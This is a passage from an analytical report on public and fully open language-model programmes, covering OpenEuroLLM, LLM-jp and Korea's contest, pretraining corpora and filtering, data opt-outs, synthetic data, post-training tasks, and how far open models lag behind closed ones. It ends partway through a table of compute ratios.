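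Before then the partners mainly trained small models. In July 2025 they released 38 models with 2.15 billion parameters, each trained on a single language, according to OpenEuroLLM's *Release of 38 Monolingual 2.15B LLMs Trained on HPLT v2* (2025). They also trained a series of 2-billion-parameter models on 4 trillion tokens each to find the best mix of languages. By the usual formula, training eleven of those would take as much compute as training Prelude.

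In March 2026, after the December grant, Hajič said that "securing more compute for creating the final models" was still a significant challenge.

Spreading the work over several supercomputers requires extra engineering. Leonardo has NVIDIA's A100 chips, MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona has the newer H100, and LUMI has chips from AMD. Training software tuned for one type of chip needs changes to run well on another, as Marin found when it moved from Google's chips to NVIDIA's. OpenEuroLLM spent part of its first year on software that works across several machines, and it put shared copies of its datasets on three of them. Using several machines makes the project less dependent on any one centre, but the extra work delays the first large training run.

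Having 20 partners also slows publication. Each partner must give the others 30 days' notice before publishing so they can check for conflicts over intellectual property and confidentiality, according to *Communication, Dissemination and Exploitation Strategy* (Ramírez Sánchez, 2025). Marin, by contrast, posts its experiments before it runs them. The notice period alone can't explain a four-month delay. The late arrival of the large grant probably explains more, since the consortium could not commit to a long training run without it.

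The Swiss team avoided most of these problems. It worked with one supercomputing centre on one machine and released a 70-billion-parameter model 15 months before Prelude.

### Japan's LLM-jp

The National Institute of Informatics (NII), a public research institute in Tokyo, leads LLM-jp, which started in May 2023. According to *LLM-jp* (2024), Japanese made up only 0.11 percent of GPT-3's training data, so the model was worse at understanding and writing Japanese than English. The paper also warns that Japanese culture could lose visibility if models trained mainly on English became the global standard, and that relying entirely on foreign models could send the country's intellectual assets abroad.

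LLM-jp is a research community that had over 2,700 members from universities and companies by April 2026, according to NII's *生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発* (2026). Members share results in meetings and on Slack, and a research centre at NII builds the models with them.

The table compares LLM-jp's main models with Prelude. The compute figures follow the usual formula.

| Model | Release | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Training compute (FLOP) |
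|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-3 172B | December 2024 | 172 | 2.1 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | April 2026 | 8.6 | 12 | 6.2 × 10²³ |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | April 2026 | 3.8 | 12 | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| Prelude 9B | December 2026 | 9.1 | 10 | 5.5 × 10²³ |

The 172B model took about twice as much compute as Olmo 3 32B, and almost as much as the largest K2-Horizon model. According to labindex's *NII*, half of its training text was Japanese and the rest was English and code, and the computing came from Google Cloud Japan and the Japanese company SAKURA Internet. The model had only 12 training tokens per parameter, so, like BLOOM, it was probably too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

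For LLM-jp-4, the next generation, NII trained two models much smaller than the 172B model on almost six times as many tokens. It used ABCI 3.0, a supercomputer that another public research institute runs. Each model took less than a third of the compute used for the 172B model.

#### Results against closed models

labindex credits the 172B model with beating GPT-4 on Japanese MT-Bench, a test in which another language model grades a chatbot's answers. If so, LLM-jp matched GPT-4 after 21 months in that respect. The evidence is thin, since it consists of one test in one language and a secondhand report.

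The case for LLM-jp-4 is better because NII itself reported that the new models beat GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on both the Japanese and English MT-Bench. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the lag on this test is about 23 months. Qwen3-8B came out in April 2025, a year before the Japanese models.

Twenty-three months is probably too low an estimate of the lag in general ability. MT-Bench rewards clear, helpful conversation, which a small model can learn from good post-training, and is less of a test of factual knowledge or long programming tasks. In the subtitle of its Japanese announcement, NII claims the lead only on some benchmarks.

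#### What LLM-jp publishes

LLM-jp offers its models, training corpora and software for download. For LLM-jp-4, NII kept the Open Source Initiative's definition in mind and chose training text that others can also obtain, including public web data and government and parliamentary documents.

Anyone repeating the training may still have to collect some sources themselves, and some may disappear, as with Marin. But LLM-jp required open data when it selected the corpus, so it didn't have to work out afterwards what it could release. NII plans larger models by the end of March 2027.

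### South Korea's contest

South Korea, by contrast, made its national programme a competition. In June 2025 the government announced a project to build an "independent AI foundation model", known in Korean as Dokpamo. The Ministry of Science and ICT picked five teams, each leading a consortium: Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI. NC AI's consortium included ETRI, a government-funded research institute that planned a model with about 100 billion parameters.

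The ministry had intended to drop one team in January 2026 but dropped two. NC AI scored too low in the benchmark, expert and user evaluations, according to Venture Square. Naver Cloud failed a test of "sovereignty".

#### What "from scratch" means

The dispute over Naver concerned the weights of an encoder, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). An encoder converts images or sound into a form that a language model can process. A developer that uses someone else's trained encoder can still train its own language model, but it has not trained the whole system.

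Naver's case shows that "from scratch" can refer to several parts of a model. A strict rule would exclude any borrowed design, and so would exclude Prelude, whose layout follows Qwen 3. A looser rule would require only that a team train every weight itself, which Prelude's developers did for their text-only model. An even looser rule would apply only to the language model and let a team borrow the encoder. None of these rules covers training text generated by a foreign model, which gave K2-Horizon much of its ability.

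Requiring a team to train all its own weights is a sensible test of independence, because a team that has done so can do it again if a supplier withdraws. But a team should know the rule before it designs its model. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports a complaint that the evaluators had not considered Naver's explanation. The ministry gave the teams ten days to object before finalizing the results.

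The ministry then offered one extra place, with chips, data and the title "K-AI company". The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) reports that Naver Cloud, NC AI and the internet company Kakao said they weren't considering it, and that many in the industry thought the risk of trying again outweighed the benefit. Only two groups applied, led by the smaller companies Motif Technologies and Trillion Labs, according to Digital Today, and Motif got the place.

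#### The second round

In August 2026 the ministry cut Motif and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. Motif had scored high on the Artificial Analysis index, and vice minister Ryu Je-myung called its results remarkable for such a small organisation. He said it lost mainly because of a lower usability score, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). The contest therefore considers usability as well as capability.

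The three remaining teams will receive 1,000 NVIDIA B200 chips, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026). Even if that is the total for all three, each team will have more than twice the computing power OpenEuroLLM used for Prelude, based on the chips' advertised top speeds.

According to Money Today (2026), the ministry judged the gap between Korean models and the global frontier to be significant and is considering a major restructuring of the project. It plans to choose two teams in the third evaluation and to rethink how it supports them.

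#### Open-weight, not fully open

LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage have released model weights, but no Korean team is known to have published its full training data, code and recipe. Their models therefore count only as open-weight, whether or not they pass the sovereignty test.

Secrecy makes the tournament more wasteful, because each team has to find its own data mixture and may repeat mistakes that another team has already made. When a team drops out, the others can build on its training only if it publishes its work. In LLM-jp or OpenEuroLLM, others can still learn from a failed experiment.

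### Many small runs or one large one

Critics say public programmes divide too little money among too many projects. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief* calls the EU's existing AI initiatives extensive but fragmented, and says they aim largely to help private companies enter the market. It recommends that the EU support a family of open-source models under democratic control.

Europe pays for overlapping models. EuroLLM, a separate project from OpenEuroLLM, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 400 chips of MareNostrum 5. Its later 22-billion-parameter model covers 35 languages, including all 24 official EU ones, according to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026). The Latvian company Tilde used 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI to train a 30-billion-parameter model, which it released in September 2025, according to the European Commission's *Europe's Open-Source AI Landscape*. Prelude came out after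 all three and is about the same size as the smallest.

The projects do share some work. For example, OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM together built a large collection of translated training text. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes the collection, lists separate grants of computing time on three EuroHPC supercomputers and from Norway's national computing service.

By a rough calculation, OpenEuroLLM's grant of 10 million GPU-hours, if concentrated on one run, would be enough to train the largest K2-Horizon model, which was roughly six months behind closed ones. Even at the speed BigScience got from A100 chips in 2022, the grant would supply 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training that model took about 2.5 × 10²⁴. The comparison somewhat overstates what Europe could do, because it leaves out IFM's experiments and the computing used to generate its synthetic text, and because one run can't easily span four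 supercomputers. But it suggests that OpenEuroLLM's slow progress owes as much to how the computing time arrived and how many purposes it had to serve as to the total amount.

Supporters of these programmes reply that the aim was never to win on general benchmarks. K2-Horizon, for instance, is a poor substitute for a European model because only about 7 percent of its pretraining mixture was in languages other than English.

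The language argument is strongest for languages that large companies neglect. Apertus translates into Romansh far better than the other models its team tested, but it trails Qwen on most multilingual tests. LLM-jp-4 beat a Qwen model of similar size in Japanese, though the Qwen model was a year old. OpenEuroLLM acknowledges that Prelude performs best in languages with plenty of text, so the project has yet to show that it serves Europe's smaller languages well.

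Independence is harder to judge. In *Large language models as attributes of statehood*, Kayser-Bril (2026) writes that control of language models is becoming a matter of state and that geopolitics forms the background to Europe's investment in them. Charles University reports that one of OpenEuroLLM's partners wants people to be able to run a model locally without paying for a service. They can already do that with Qwen or Kimi, but developing a home-grown model adds the ability to train a replacement if foreign companies stop releasing weights.

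Reproducing frontier models takes skilled engineers as well as chips. Public programmes train engineers who would otherwise have few places outside large companies to learn this work, and Motif's high score suggests that even a small Korean group can now do it well. But a programme can lose them quickly. Ai2, which had a larger computing budget than OpenEuroLLM, lost much of its Olmo team to Microsoft within months.

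## Access to training data

Public programmes struggle to get chips and keep engineers, but most of their pretraining text is free. OpenEuroLLM, Marin and the Apertus team all used public corpora that other groups had already collected and cleaned. The largest of these corpora now contain about as much text as companies train on, so a shortage of English text no longer explains much of the programmes' lag behind companies. Post-training data is harder to get because post-training needs tasks rather than documents, and few good tasks are public.

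### From the Pile to 30 trillion tokens

EleutherAI assembled the Pile in 2020 to train its open versions of GPT-3. *The Pile* (2021) describes 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources. Filtered web pages made up 18 percent of the text, and the rest included scientific papers, books and computer code. BigScience's ROOTS, the multilingual corpus behind BLOOM, was about twice as large.

In April 2023 the company Together and several partners published RedPajama, which they had reconstructed from Meta's description of its LLaMA training data. OpenLLaMA's developers used it two months later. Later corpora were much larger:

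| Corpus | Published | Main developer | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | December 2020 | EleutherAI | 825 GiB |
| ROOTS | 2022 | BigScience | 1.6 terabytes |
| RedPajama | April 2023 | Together | 1.2 trillion tokens |
| Dolma | August 2023 | Ai2 | 3 trillion tokens |
| FineWeb | April 2024 | Hugging Face | 15 trillion tokens |
| DCLM-Baseline | June 2024 | Universities and companies | 3.8 trillion tokens |
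| Nemotron-CC | December 2024 | NVIDIA | 6.3 trillion tokens |
| Common Pile | June 2025 | EleutherAI | 8 terabytes |
| FinePDFs | September 2025 | Hugging Face | 3 trillion tokens |
| HPLT 3.0 | November 2025 | European universities | 30 trillion tokens |

The Pile has roughly 220 billion tokens at about four bytes per token, so HPLT 3.0 is more than 100 times larger. DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 were each trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, according to *Common Corpus* (2025). Adding up the sizes in the table doesn't show that a group could reach that range, because many of these corpora contain the same web pages.

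Other languages have far less text than English. Hartel and Dürr explain in *Sauerkraut, Not Burgers* that the German company Aleph Alpha wanted 4 trillion tokens of German but found only 1.94 trillion in open datasets. The company filtered or generated another 2 trillion itself, partly because the open datasets could not supply a steady flow of recent text. German is one of the best-supplied languages after English, so groups working in smaller languages face a worse shortage.

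### How a web crawl becomes training text

Most of these corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has taken snapshots of the web since 2007. It now holds about 10 petabytes (Hall, 2026, *There is no posttraining data commons*) and supplied about 60 percent of GPT-3's training data.

Raw web pages make poor training text because menus, adverts and cookie notices surround the main text, and many pages are spam. Oepen, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) built the HPLT 3.0 dataset in a typical series of steps. They extracted the text from each page, identified its language, removed duplicates, labelled what remained for quality and personal information, and selected the documents to keep.

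Comparing every pair among billions of pages to find near-copies would take far too long, so Hugging Face used a shortcut called MinHash for FineWeb. A program cuts each page into overlapping runs of five words, uses a hash function to give each run a random-looking but repeatable number, and keeps only the page's smallest number. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number equals the share of all their distinct runs that appear in both.

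The program repeats this with 112 hash functions and sorts the results into 14 groups of eight. It treats two pages as copies if all eight numbers match in at least one group, which happens with probability

P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

It therefore catches 77 percent of pairs that share three-quarters of their runs, but only 5 percent of pairs that share half.

Developers then use simple rules to discard pages with, for example, too many repeated lines. For many recent corpora, they also score the remaining pages with a classifier and keep only the highest-scoring ones.

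### Better text in place of more compute

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this last step matters. It set up DCLM, a contest to build the best training dataset. Entrants can draw on the same pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and must use the same model design, training code and amount of compute. Any sizeable difference in scores therefore comes from the choice of text.

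Li and colleagues found that the most important filter was a small classifier, which they trained to distinguish ordinary web pages from good answers to instructions and popular explanations on a Reddit forum. They kept the 10 percent of documents it scored highest. After all the filtering, 3.8 trillion tokens remained, less than 2 percent of the pool.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens of this text, with some code and mathematics added. It scored 64 percent on the knowledge test MMLU, 6.6 points higher than MAP-Neo, the best earlier model with open data. It also took 40 percent less compute to train than MAP-Neo. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66 percent but took 6.6 times as much compute as the new model.

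The last two comparisons are less controlled than the contest because the models differ in more than their training text. The classifier also favours pages that resemble answers to questions, so some of the gain may be specific to tests like MMLU. But a later paper, *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025), reports that filtering the multilingual version of FineWeb gave similar performance with as little as 15 percent of the tokens.

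Developers can also compare corpora by training identical models on each. LAION's *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* did this with eight public corpora and models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. The high-quality part of NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC ranked first, followed by DCLM-Baseline and then FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb.

*Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that filtering training text can increase what a model eventually learns only if the unfiltered text differs from the target text, which is what developers want the model to predict. If the two match, filtering can only help the model learn the same things sooner. Developers can check for a difference with little compute by taking a model trained on unfiltered text and comparing its prediction error on that text with its error on the target text.

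A raw web crawl differs a lot from a science exam, so filtering the crawl could help in both ways. Closed companies can use the same published filters, and presumably have private ones too. Better filtering therefore doesn't by itself shorten the lag behind them, but it lets a group with a fixed grant reach a score it couldn't otherwise afford.

### Taking Prelude's data apart

Prelude 9B shows how much open groups reuse each other's work. OpenEuroLLM names nine sources for its training text:

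| Source | Developer | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | Universities, Apple, Toyota Research Institute and others | English web pages |
| Nemotron-CC | NVIDIA | English web pages, some rewritten by models |
| Olmo-mix | Ai2 | Mostly web pages from DCLM |
| FinePDFs | Hugging Face | PDF documents |
| HPLT 3.0 | European universities | Web pages in almost 200 languages |
| MultiSynt/MT | OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM | Translations of Nemotron-CC |
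| StarCoder | Hugging Face and ServiceNow | Code |
| MegaMath | LLM360 | Mathematics |
| FineMath | Hugging Face | Mathematics |

These nine sources are not fully independent. Ai2 built the Olmo mix largely from DCLM, and MultiSynt/MT consists of translated Nemotron-CC text. Most of the web text, PDFs and mathematics originally comes from Common Crawl. A mistake in one upstream corpus, such as test questions that the filters missed, can therefore spread to many models that seem unrelated.

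Companies supplied much of the data. NVIDIA made Nemotron-CC, and Hugging Face made or helped make three of the other sources. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) also lists Google among the companies behind well-known corpora, and notes that most such work has focused on English. The EU funded OpenEuroLLM and the European universities behind HPLT, so public money went mainly to languages that companies had neglected.

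Each group that reuses a shared corpus must still judge for itself whether it may lawfully train on the text. OpenEuroLLM's *Initial Training Data Catalogue* warns that listing a dataset is not a judgement of its legal suitability.

### NVIDIA's deal to buy Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts most of the public corpora and makes some of them. NVIDIA has a $12.9 billion deal to buy the company. In October 2026 the US Justice Department was examining whether the purchase would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

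If the purchase goes through, NVIDIA will own the developer or co-developer of four of Prelude's nine sources, and it will run the site where most open groups publish. A fifth source, MultiSynt/MT, is based on NVIDIA's text. NVIDIA has good reason to keep the site useful, because people who train models buy chips. It has less reason to help groups that train on chips from Google or AMD, or to store petabytes of data for free indefinitely.

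Open groups have few other places to host their data. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, found that companies own all the main sites for hosting models. They suggest two non-profit alternatives, Codeberg and Zenodo, but Zenodo mainly stores academic datasets and code, and a pretraining corpus can take up tens of terabytes. OpenEuroLLM's copies on European supercomputers offer some protection, at least for groups with access to those machines.

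### Text that is no longer available

Part of the Pile has been removed from public download. About an eighth of its training mix came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books taken from a pirate site. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) credits the collection to the developer Shawn Presser. In August 2023 the site that hosted Books3 removed it after a demand from the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group.

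Anyone can still download the models that EleutherAI trained on the Pile, but the full original text is no longer available from an official source. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, a participant raised the takedown request as a problem for judging whether Pythia, one of the best-documented models, is open. A model that is fully open at release can therefore lose that status later, even if its developer changes nothing.

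Other text disappears because nobody maintains it. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* reports that when the team built the dataset, it tried to download many documents again from their original addresses and found far more of the older links dead than it had expected. Old crawls are valuable partly because they hold the only convenient copies of such pages.

Website owners have also begun to refuse the use of their content for training. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues of the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, audited 14,000 web domains that supply common training corpora. They looked at restrictions in the sites' robots.txt files and terms of service.

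In one year, from 2023 to 2024, robots.txt restrictions put about 5 percent of the text in C4, an older Google corpus, off limits. Among the most important and actively maintained sites in C4, the figure was 28 percent. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of the text, so developers who obey them can use much less of C4 than those who obey only robots.txt.

Restrictions have probably grown since. The Apertus team removed 8 percent of its English tokens under an opt-out rule based on files from January 2025, although it started from a different collection. In July 2025 the internet company Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. Hall cites Cloudflare's finding that AI now accounts for more than half of all crawler traffic.

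Websites that block crawlers can hurt open groups more than the companies they mainly want to stop. The largest companies run their own crawlers and can pay publishers for access. Universities rely on a shared archive, Common Crawl, so a site that blocks Common Crawl's crawler cuts them all off at once. Hall argues that truly open language models can't exist without continued access to Common Crawl.

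### What obeying owners costs in ability

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), a Swiss group that includes Apertus co-lead Imanol Schlag, measured how respecting opt-outs affects model performance. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on web text with and without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. Leaving out these sites made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge, but leaving out the major publishers made the models worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine.

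This partly supports the Apertus team's view that its rules do little harm to model performance. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can't retain many rare facts, so excluding the sites that contain them may make little difference. It could harm a 70-billion-parameter model more. The experiment also measured the effect of opt-outs as of early 2025, and the harm will grow if more well-edited sites opt out.

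Using only openly licensed text is a much stricter rule, and EleutherAI assembled the Common Pile to test it. *The Common Pile v0.1* explains that the group consulted lawyers to decide which licences were open enough, and settled on a definition from the Open Knowledge Foundation. That definition allows share-alike licences, which require people who adapt a work to release the result on similar terms.

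EleutherAI and its partners trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the Common Pile, one on 1 trillion tokens and one on 2 trillion. The models performed about as well as the 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of compute. At that scale, restricting the training data by licence lowered average performance only slightly.

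OpenEuroLLM (2026) claims that models trained on MixtureVitae, a mostly permissively licensed corpus it developed with LAION and others, match or beat those trained on FineWeb-Edu or DCLM, especially in mathematics and code. But MixtureVitae also includes model-generated text, much of it suited to those subjects. The comparison therefore shows that a group can avoid most legally doubtful text and still train a model that does well on these tests, but not that licensed web pages are as useful for training as unlicensed ones.

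The quantity of open data is the bigger obstacle. The Paris start-up Pleias offers Common Corpus, which records the licence and origin of every document. Langlais (2025), in *Rethinking AI infrastructure after the synthetic turn*, calls it the largest fully open pretraining corpus, at 2 trillion tokens. Recent open-weight models trained on 7 to 18 times as much.

Libraries could add to the supply of training data. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* (2025) describes Institutional Books, a collection from Harvard's law library that came out in the same week as the Common Pile. It has nearly a million scanned books but only about 240 billion tokens. Even several more collections of that size would leave open groups well short of 14 trillion tokens.

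### Text written by models

Synthetic text can fill some of this gap. Developers can make it by rewriting or translating existing pages, or by generating new problems and solutions. Nearly a third of Nemotron-CC is text that models rewrote or generated from web pages, and almost half of K2-Horizon's pretraining text was synthetic.

MultiSynt/MT is a dataset of about 4.8 trillion tokens, made by translating 100 billion tokens of high-quality English from Nemotron-CC into 36 European languages. According to the paper's abstract, as reproduced by OpenTrain, models trained on this text needed roughly 72 percent fewer tokens to match the final score of models trained on HPLT 2.0, a corpus of original web pages.

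That is a large saving for languages with little good text online. But the 4.8 trillion tokens contain only the facts found in 100 billion tokens, repeated in each language. A model trained on them learns the content of English-language websites in Latvian or Maltese, but little about Latvia or Malta. Learning about those countries still requires original text in their languages.

Generated problems may come with wrong answers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that checks each candidate example after a model creates it. The pipeline compares the example with reference answers or checks it independently, by running code, using another model to judge it, or seeing whether several attempts at a solution agree. It then keeps the example, discards it, or sends it back for a limited number of repairs. IFM skipped most such checks for K2-Horizon's pretraining text, so developers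 disagree on how useful these checks are.

Distillation adds legal questions. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use the output of their closed models to build competing models. The licences of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS contain no such ban, which is one reason open groups rely on open-weight models as teachers. The ban binds the customer who accepted it, but it is less clear whether it binds someone who later downloads the output from a public dataset.

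A permissive licence on the teacher model also does not show whether its maker had permission to use the training text. Rewriting or translating a protected page may not remove the original owner's rights.

As with K2-Horizon, other groups can reuse the exact synthetic text only if its makers publish it, because rerunning the generating program produces different text.

### Documents are plentiful, tasks are not

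People had put an enormous amount of text online before anyone wanted to train language models on it. Hall argues that post-training has had no comparable supply of existing data. It uses tasks rather than the documents used in pretraining, and people rarely record tasks in a form that a model can attempt repeatedly.

According to Hall, a reinforcement learning task needs a world to act in, tools for acting, a clear intent, and a grader that decides whether the attempt succeeded. A document might record the final decision on an insurance claim, for example, but a model learning to settle claims would also need the company's software, the customer's replies and some way to judge a different decision, and usually nobody has saved these.

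Software is the main exception. Programmers keep every earlier version of their code, describe problems in writing, and write automatic tests. In principle, a developer can reset a project to just before somebody fixed a bug, ask a model to fix that bug, and run the tests.

Even there, few records become usable tasks. The makers of SWE-bench, a well-known programming test, collected about 90,000 proposed changes from 12 projects written in the programming language Python:

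| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Proposed changes collected | About 90,000 |
| Accepted, linked to a described problem, and with changed tests | 11,407 |
| Still possible to run | 2,294 |

OpenAI later hired 93 experienced developers to review 1,699 of the remaining tasks. They flagged more than two-thirds for removal because of vague instructions, unfair tests or other serious faults. OpenAI kept 500, and a later audit found faults in about a sixth of those. At these rates, less than 1 percent of the original 90,000 changes, or roughly 600, would yield sound tasks.

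Newer methods do better. IFM, for example, used models to turn proposed changes into coding tasks and recorded 2.3 million attempts at them. But Hall's comparison still holds: preparing web text mostly means selecting it, while preparing tasks is closer to manufacturing, because some of the necessary information was never written down.

Companies that can afford them buy training environments and expert demonstrations, in which a doctor, lawyer or programmer works through a problem so that a model can imitate the steps. Some new laboratories also buy closed datasets from brokers, according to Feuer. Outsiders can't repeat work that relies on a purchased dataset, because the seller has to keep it private to sell it to many customers.

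Nathan Lambert, who now runs the post-training non-profit Trillium Labs, thinks this stage is moving out of reach for most groups. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), he compares the situation with pretraining in early 2023, when few outside large companies could afford it. He thinks the problem can be solved with enough funding and commitment.

The comparison is encouraging, since RedPajama and Dolma appeared later in 2023 and Ai2 was training its own models by the following year. Hall's argument suggests that a repeat will take longer. Those corpora were built from an archive that already existed, and nobody has an equivalent archive of tasks. Lambert (2026), *My recent talks on the state of post-training &amp; open models*, lists open environments among six research questions that Lambert considers badly neglected.

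### Building tasks in the open

Ai2's DR Tulu 2, released on 1 December 2026, is a research agent, which answers a question by searching, reading and searching again. During training, such an agent may search more than 100 times per attempt and about 10 million times in all. Most developers pay a commercial search service for this, and the service's limits can slow training more than a lack of chips does.

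Ai2 wrote a program, DR-Anything, that builds a private substitute for the web. It takes a collection of documents and a few names, facts or sample questions, and generates research questions, grading criteria and a local search engine. In Ai2's experiments, search fees fell from $4,548 to $17.52, and the average time spent waiting for results in each attempt fell from 186 seconds to 0.8.

The cheaper searches let Ai2 train on longer tasks, with up to 150 tool calls per attempt. Ai2 reports that the 4-billion-parameter agent beat the strongest earlier open agent, Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, by an average of 9.7 points on ten benchmarks, and performed no worse when it moved from the simulation to the live web. Ai2 trained the agent without distillation. It has also published the simulated environments, so other groups can train on the same tasks.

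DR-Anything works well because research agents work with documents, which open groups already have. Ai2 in effect turned the old kind of public data into the new kind. Code can be used in a similar way. But accountants and hospital administrators depend on private software and records, so a group that wants to openly train a model for their work would need an employer willing to publish a realistic copy of both.

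## The cases compared by lag and compute, and what they imply

Open groups train on much the same public text, yet their results differ widely. K2-Horizon was about six months behind closed models. Apertus was more than two years behind, although its Swiss team used almost three times as much compute.

### The fully open models side by side

The table lists the main fully open models since BLOOM, followed by two models from chip companies. The last column gives the lag behind closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. A dash marks missing evidence.

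| Model | Release | Main funder | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Compute (FLOP) | Published besides weights and code | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | France | 176 | 0.37 | 3.9 × 10²³ | Under half of the datasets | — |
| LLM-jp-3 172B | December 2024 | Japan | 172 | 2.1 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Training corpus | — |
| OLMo 2 32B | March 2025 | Ai2 | 32 | 6.6 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | All data, checkpoints | — |
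| Apertus 1.0 70B | September 2025 | Switzerland | 70 | 15 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | Scripts that rebuild the data, checkpoints | — |
| Olmo 3 32B | November 2025 | Ai2 | 32 | 5.8 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | All data, checkpoints | — |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | April 2026 | Japan | 8.6 | 12 | 6.2 × 10²³ | Most data | — |
| K2-Horizon 375B | September 2026 | MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi | 23.6 | 17.3 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Most pretraining data, checkpoints | 6 |
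| Snowball 67B | October 2026 | Google (chips) | 2 | 10 | 1.2 × 10²³ | Programs that fetch the data | — |
| Marin 535B | Pretraining ended November 2026 | Huang Foundation | 23 | 18 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | Programs that fetch the data | — |
| Prelude 9B | December 2026 | EU and partners | 9.1 | 10 | 5.5 × 10²³ | Data except the last fifth, checkpoints | — |
| Instella-MoE | 2026 | AMD | 2.8 | 7.1 | 1.2 × 10²³ | Data mixtures, checkpoints | — |
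| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | NVIDIA | 55 | — | — | Part of the data | — |

K2-Horizon's lag is now fairly well established at 6.0 to 6.5 months. Its score corresponds to about 45 on version 4.1 of the index, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44. *How far behind is open-source AI?* identifies Claude Sonnet 4.6, released on 17 February 2026, as the first closed model to match V4 Pro. GPT-5.4 scored 51 on 5 March, so a closed model first reached 45 between those two dates.

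Few of the other models have a current score on either of the main indexes. None of the fourteen most open models on Artificial Analysis's openness leaderboard has a score on the current Intelligence Index. Epoch AI lists training compute for OLMo 2 13B but no score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Comparisons with models that have ECI scores give rough lags for two more cases. Ai2 calls OLMo 2 32B the first fully open model to outperform GPT-4o mini, which scores 127.0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released 13 months before OLMo 2 32B, scores 127.8. The original GPT-4, released 24 months before, scores 126.0, which is one point below GPT-4o mini and well within the uncertainty in these scores. OLMo 2 32B was therefore 13 months behind if the earlier model must score at least as high as GPT-4o mini, and 24 months behind if a near tie counts as a match.

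Apertus 1.5 70B lost to Llama 3.3 70B on most tests, and Llama scores 127.5. Gemini 1.5 Pro had passed that level 29 months before Apertus 1.5 came out, so Apertus's lag is probably at least that long. If Apertus is no better than the original GPT-4, its lag is 40 months.

The lags for BLOOM (25 months), LLM-jp-4 (23 months) and Snowball (nine to fifteen months) are not directly comparable. BLOOM's is based on English tests from 2022 and LLM-jp-4's on a conversation test, while Snowball's is measured against open-weight models of similar size.

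### Two chip companies' models

NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall just short of full openness. Artificial Analysis awards up to 18 points for weights, licences, data, methods and code, then converts the total to a scale of 100. Olmo 3, Apertus and K2-V2 each score 89, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scores 83. The difference comes entirely from access to data, because NVIDIA discloses its full data mixture but shares only a substantial part of the text, while the other three developers share all of it.

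Newer Nemotron models seem to be more open than older ones. Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 67, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Llama Nemotron ranks only 38th on the European Open Source AI Index, but NVIDIA built that model on Meta's weights.

AMD's Instella-MoE is more open than Nemotron. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a release that includes the training code, settings, data mixtures and a checkpoint from every major stage. AMD trained the model, which has 16 billion parameters in total, from scratch on public text datasets. Pretraining used about half as much compute as it did for Olmo 3 7B, but after post-training Instella-MoE averaged 73.2 on AMD's tests, slightly ahead of Olmo's 72.0.

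AMD also reduced the time chips spend waiting for tokens to travel between them, a delay that had slowed Marin's mixtures of experts. AMD lets the next calculation start with slightly outdated values while the tokens are in transit, which made pretraining 12.7 percent faster. In a trial on 200 billion tokens, the altered model scored 50.38 and the standard design 50.33.

NVIDIA and AMD both benefit when more people train models, so they have a commercial reason to publish recipes. But neither company's models match the leading ones. K2-Horizon beat NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra on every test IFM highlighted, and AMD's Instella-MoE is a small model.

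### Compute ratios to closed models

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of several closed models from 2023 to 2025, but not of the leading ones of 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The table gives the ratio of each closed model's training compute to that of each of four fully open models.

| | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | GPT-4.5 (2025) | Grok 4 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
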